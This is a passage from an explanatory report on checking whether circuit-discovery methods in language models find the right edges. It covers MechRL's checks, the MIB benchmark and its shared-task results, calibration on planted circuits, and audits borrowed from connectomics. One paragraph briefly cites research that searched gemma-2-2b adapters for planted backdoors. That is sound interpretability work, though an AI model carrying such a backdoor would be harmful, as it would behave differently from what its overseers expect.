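where b is the number of randomised models whose circuits score at least as high as the real one. If 2 of 99 do, p is 0.03. The title alludes to a brain-imaging demonstration that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because the analysis did not correct for its many comparisons.

This control can expose a search method that finds convincing circuits where none exist, as subnetwork probing seemed to do to some extent on Conmy and colleagues' reset networks. A low p-value means that the score depends on what the model learned in training. The edges could still be wrong, since a circuit with only half of the real mechanism could also score better than the circuits from every randomised model.

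### MechRL's three checks

*MechRL* applies three checks to the circuits its trained agent finds. The recovery check tests whether a circuit contains the components that people had already identified for the behaviour. The necessity check tests whether the behaviour collapses when researchers delete the circuit from the full model. The specificity check tests whether a random subgraph of the same size fails to reproduce the behaviour.

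The circuits did well on all three. They contained nearly all of the known components, though their size made that easier. On all seven behaviours that the agent had not trained on, faithfulness after deletion was between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 is the score of an empty circuit and 1 is a perfect match. The random subgraphs scored 0.00 every time.

But none of the three checks is good at detecting spurious edges. If you add 100 useless edges to a correct circuit, it still contains the known components, deleting it still destroys the behaviour, and a random subgraph of the new size will probably still fail. The agent's circuit for gendered pronouns had 628 edges, contained all seven known components, and scored 0.997 on faithfulness. ACDC reached 0.94 on the same task and measure with only 67 edges. The agent's extra edges may explain some of the 0.06 difference, but most of the 628 can't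 be essential to the behaviour.

*MechRL* also makes a harder comparison than the random one, testing each of the agent's circuits against the same number of top-ranked edges from EAP-IG, which had supplied the agent's 3,000 candidate edges. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. This is better evidence that the agent added something, because the EAP-IG edges also appeared to matter. However, the comparison still uses faithfulness, which the agent was rewarded for in training.

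### A shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares circuit discovery methods using the same models, prompts and metrics. Its tasks include indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and its four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. It includes a task for a given model only if the model answers correctly at least 75% of the time. Entrants can't see the final test prompts, which for IOI use new names and objects.

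Entrants submit either a score for every edge or a set of finished circuits. MIB then measures normalised faithfulness at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, which gives a curve. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The second measure is the circuit–model distance that Tan and colleagues also used, the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. Three invented sets of circuits have the following scores if their faithfulness is the same at every size:

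| Circuits | Faithfulness | Performance ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave out heads that oppose the right answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave out heads that support the right answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Circuits that do the task better than the model score higher on the performance ratio, which makes it useful for finding the parts that help. The distance is better suited to explaining what the model does, because a circuit scores well by matching the model, including the parts that make it worse at the task.

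Small circuits contribute very little to either score, although many researchers want circuits smaller than 1% of the model's size. If a method's circuits were useless up to that size and perfect above it, its distance would be only about 0.01.

MIB also includes a planted model, for which it reports edge AUROC. This is the only part of the benchmark that tests whether a method found the right edges.

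#### Results of the shared task

In 2025, three teams entered eight discovery methods in a competition on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives the results on the hidden test prompts. The table shows some of the IOI results alongside the planted model.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Ratio, GPT-2 small | Ratio, Qwen-2.5 | Edge AUROC, planted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
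| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – | 0.44 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| Entry: average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 | – |
| Entry: filtered edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 | – |
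| Entry: whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 | – |

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning. To save time, they started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues recalculated EAP-IG's scores on resampled prompts and discarded edges that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. They also controlled the balance of helpful and harmful edges in the circuit. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges. Averaging did best on the performance ratio and filtering did well on distance, so the organisers concluded there was no clear winner.

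The averaging entry's ratio of 2.43 and distance of 0.03 must come from different sets of circuits, because a curve that averages 2.43 has a distance of at least 1.43. A researcher who wants to use the method to explain a model still has to choose between the two sets.

None of the entries has been scored on the planted model. The older methods that have been scored on it rank differently by behaviour than by edge recovery. On GPT-2 small, EAP with mean ablation had about ten times the distance of EAP-IG with blended inputs, but it recovered the planted edges better. One planted model isn't enough to determine which ranking to trust. Faithfulness can also rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher, so small differences in distance are weak evidence of which circuit has the right edges.

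The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers still use its measures. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a new method scored about as well as EAP and EAP-IG across three tasks and four model families. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses MIB to test a replacement for the gradient calculation in its two best attribution methods. On IOI, the leading methods are already so close to zero distance that they have little room to improve. There is more room on harder tasks, such as the more difficult science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best distance listed in the shared task was 0.18.

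MIB therefore helps researchers choose a method, but it doesn't validate the circuit they then find for a new behaviour.

### Calibrating a method on a planted circuit

Researchers could estimate the errors in an unknown circuit by first planting a known one in the same model. Masiak and colleagues came close in gemma-2-2b, where they searched the same kind of adapters for planted and unplanted backdoors. But they knew only where the planted circuits were, and a full calibration needs a list of the true edges.

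Suppose researchers plant a new behaviour in GPT-2 small through a circuit of 200 known edges. Their search returns 250 edges, including 150 of the planted ones, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. They then run the same search on a natural behaviour, and it returns 400 edges. If precision is the same, 240 of these are real and 160 are spurious. If recall is also the same, the true circuit has 320 edges, and the search missed 80 of them.

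The answer depends on which rates carry over from the planted circuit. There, the search wrongly accepted 100 of the 32,291 edges outside the circuit, or 0.31%. If this rate carries over instead of precision, only about 100 of the 400 edges are spurious, and the true circuit has about 400 edges, of which the search missed about 100. Neither calculation shows which edges are wrong.

One planted circuit is also too small a sample to estimate recall, because a search may find or miss connected edges together. If recall on five planted circuits ranges from 55% to 90%, and 240 of the discovered edges are real, the search could have missed anywhere from 27 to 196 real edges.

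#### Are planted and natural circuits equally hard to find?

Calibration assumes that recall is the same on the natural circuit as on the planted one. If recall on the natural circuit were 37.5%, half the planted rate, the true circuit in the example would have 640 edges, and the method would have missed 400 of them instead of 80.

There is good evidence against the assumption that planted circuits resemble natural ones. Resampling a component typically changes far more outputs in an InterpBench circuit than in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The two compiled circuits that Shi and colleagues examined passed all of their strict tests, while the IOI circuit failed all of them. The IOI circuit also has backup heads that hide the importance of the main ones, and a planted circuit may have none.

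Planting can also make a circuit more compact. In Masiak and colleagues' experiment, the typical recovered circuit was at most half as large with routing as without it. Recovery was much worse for narrow planted sets than for wide ones, so the recovery rate can vary even for one behaviour in one model.

These differences mostly suggest that natural circuits are harder to find than planted ones, but InterpBench's very small gradients may make its circuits harder for methods like EAP to find. A method's success rate on planted circuits is therefore not a reliable upper limit on its success rate on natural ones either.

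Researchers could improve the estimate by planting circuits of varying difficulty, some with weak edges or redundant paths, and using the recovery rate from those that most resemble the discovered circuit. But the discovered circuit contains only the edges the search found. If the search missed mainly weak or redundant edges, the most similar planted circuits will be easier to recover than the true circuit.

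### Which steps transfer from connectomics?

Connectomics researchers don't have complete ground truth for a brain either, so they measure a program's errors in a few small, fully labelled blocks of tissue. Circuit researchers could similarly test every edge in one small part of the computational graph, including the edges the search rejected.

A head in GPT-2 small's top layer has 432 incoming edges, 144 each for its query, key and value. Testing each edge on 100 prompts with three kinds of ablation takes 129,600 runs and gives both precision and recall for that head, as judged by single-edge ablation. Ablating all 93,096 pairs of edges to look for redundancy would take another 9.3 million runs with one kind of ablation. That is practical in a model this small, but not in one with millions of edges.

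Generalising from a sample to the whole works less well for attention heads than for fly neurons. Fly neurons look much alike from one block to the next, so a program is likely to make similar mistakes in both. Attention heads do different jobs, so the error rate at a name mover head may be a poor guide to the rate at a head that detects repetition. Researchers would need to check several heads, chosen at random from each layer, and repeat this for each behaviour.

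Audits of randomly chosen connections can be applied to neural network circuits almost unchanged once researchers agree on what counts as a real edge. FlyWire's audit was partly blind, and circuit researchers could likewise mix discovered edges with rejected ones and hide which are which, so that reviewers don't approve an edge just because a program chose it.

Circuit researchers can also use independent evidence, though it mostly helps to validate components. A successful prediction about new prompts serves a similar purpose to a light-microscope picture, which can confirm a neuron's shape better than its individual synapses. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating both names would confuse GPT-2 small. This supports the claim that the model detects repeated names, but it can't confirm each edge through which the signal is supposed to travel.
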